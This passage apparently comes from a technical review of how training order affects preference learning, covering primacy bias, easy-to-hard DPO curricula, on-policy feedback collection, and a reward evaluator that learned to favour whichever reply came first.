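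Harwani and Zheng found a similar pattern in language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models spent the first half of training on English, and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All then trained mostly on English, but those that had not started with English ended up worse at predicting English text.

This comparison changes more than the order of training, because the models that started with English also saw much more of it in total. Harwani and Zheng say training had largely converged by the end of each half, which would reduce the advantage of the extra English but not necessarily remove it. A cleaner test would give every model the same texts and change only their order.

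This kind of primacy bias also differs from anchoring. An anchored learner's final judgement stays too close to the early evidence, whereas these models became worse at learning from later data. As a remedy, Harwani and Zheng propose replacing some updates throughout training with examples from the later data, which amounts to partial shuffling. At a replacement rate of 30%, this reduced the damage in every billion-parameter test. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned a great deal and uses far less data, so the effect there could be much larger or smaller.

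### Training on easy comparisons first

In curriculum learning, researchers choose the order of training examples, usually from easy to hard. For preference data, this requires a measure of difficulty. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) uses the difference between the two responses' ratings, and counts a comparison as hard when the difference is small.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar measure with prompt complexity. A prompt counts as more complex if several sampled answers to it vary more in how predictable they are to another language model. Ordinary DPO had a win rate 22.2% lower on complex prompts with close responses than on simple prompts with clearly different ones.

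Li and colleagues report that easy-to-hard training improved on ordinary DPO. But their method also divides training into stages and updates the reference model when the policy drifts too far from it, so a comparison with ordinary DPO alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the order. Isolating the effect of order requires a control that keeps the same stages but assigns comparisons to them at random.

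Part of their explanation for the gain is unconvincing. They argue that close comparisons make the gradient noisier because the weight on each training step varies widely when the score gap is near zero. In the DPO formula, however, a gap near zero gives a weight near one half, so it should vary little. They also measured more gradient variance for comparisons labelled high in distinguishability, which is the opposite of what we would expect from their argument unless those labels refer to difficulty ranks.

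An easy-to-hard order also has a drawback if later data has more influence on the model. Close comparisons tend to have the least reliable labels, so this order puts the noisiest feedback last. Command A's training did the reverse, ending with the best labels.

### Feedback on a policy's own responses

The order of training can also change which responses a policy learns from. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a policy on a series of reward models for different users, starting each stage from the previous checkpoint. In tests with idealized feedback, user satisfaction was uniformly lower when the same stages ran in random order, with the reward models and training budget unchanged. The paper concludes that the right progression makes it possible to reach users whose preferences are hard to satisfy directly.

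Order might matter partly because in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, the policy learns from its own responses, which a reward model scores as training proceeds. Ivison and colleagues describe this as a basic difference from DPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons. If the policy never produces the kind of response a user wants, the reward model cannot reward it.

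The same problem can affect the collection of feedback. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training a policy can change the distribution of future comparisons. Suppose a flight assistant initially recommends cheap, slow flights and expensive, fast ones equally often. If a developer asks the traveller to compare randomly drawn pairs of recommendations, about half the pairs will include one flight of each kind and so show whether price or time matters more. If early feedback favours price and the developer trains the assistant until 95% of its recommendations are cheap, slow flights, only 9.5% of new pairs will include one of each. If the early feedback was misleading, the developer will need more than five times as many comparisons to get the same number of useful ones.

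As with a learner that chooses its own questions, early feedback has a lasting influence here even if the reward model interprets every comparison correctly. Shuffling the comparisons before training wouldn't help, because the missing ones were never collected. The developer could instead keep drawing some pairs from the original assistant. If half the pairs came from it, about 30% of all comparisons would include both kinds of flight.

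An experimenter could measure this effect by training several policies on different first rounds of feedback from the same people, then collecting a second round on each policy's responses. Training a new reward model on both rounds for each policy, in shuffled order, would remove most of the effect of training order. Any consistent differences that remained between these reward models would come from which comparisons the experimenter collected. None of the studies discussed here does this.

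### An evaluator that learned which reply came first

Training can also create an option position effect in a model that reads both responses together. A standard reward model can't have one because it scores each response separately. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports a severe case in an evaluator from an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator was a small network that read a language model's internal activity for two responses and predicted which one a person had preferred.

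The earlier version reported 95.2% accuracy, but its test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 comparisons, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of comparisons, the evaluator chose the first reply in both orders.

Kirin separated the effect of content from that of order. If $s(c,r)$ is the evaluator's score with the preferred reply first and $s(r,c)$ is its score with the replies swapped, then

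$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\big], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\big].$$

A positive score means the evaluator favours the first reply. On average, the order component of the score was 1.5 times as large as the content component. The evaluator was right 64.7% of the time using only the content component.

The earlier version's check for order could not detect this problem. It swapped the replies in 100 comparisons and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after the swap, but adding the same number to every score would leave that correlation unchanged. For example, if the content component is 0.8 and the order component is 1.26, the score is 2.06 before the swap and 0.46 after it. Both scores are positive, so the evaluator picks whichever reply comes first.

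The bias appeared even though the developer had swapped the replies at random during training, and it faded as training continued.

| Passes through the training data | Accuracy with the preferred reply first | Accuracy using both orders | Average order component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
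| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

On the fixed-order test, the evaluator's performance seemed to peak after two passes and then collapse, even though its ability to judge content was improving slightly. A developer who used that test to decide when to stop training would have kept the most biased version.

These results come from one evaluator built on one family of language models, so they don't show how common such a large bias is. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a model that compares robots' attempts at a task. The model was right 92.6% of the time when the successful attempt came first and 99.3% when it came second. Scoring every pair in both orders, as Kirin recommends, would reveal either bias.
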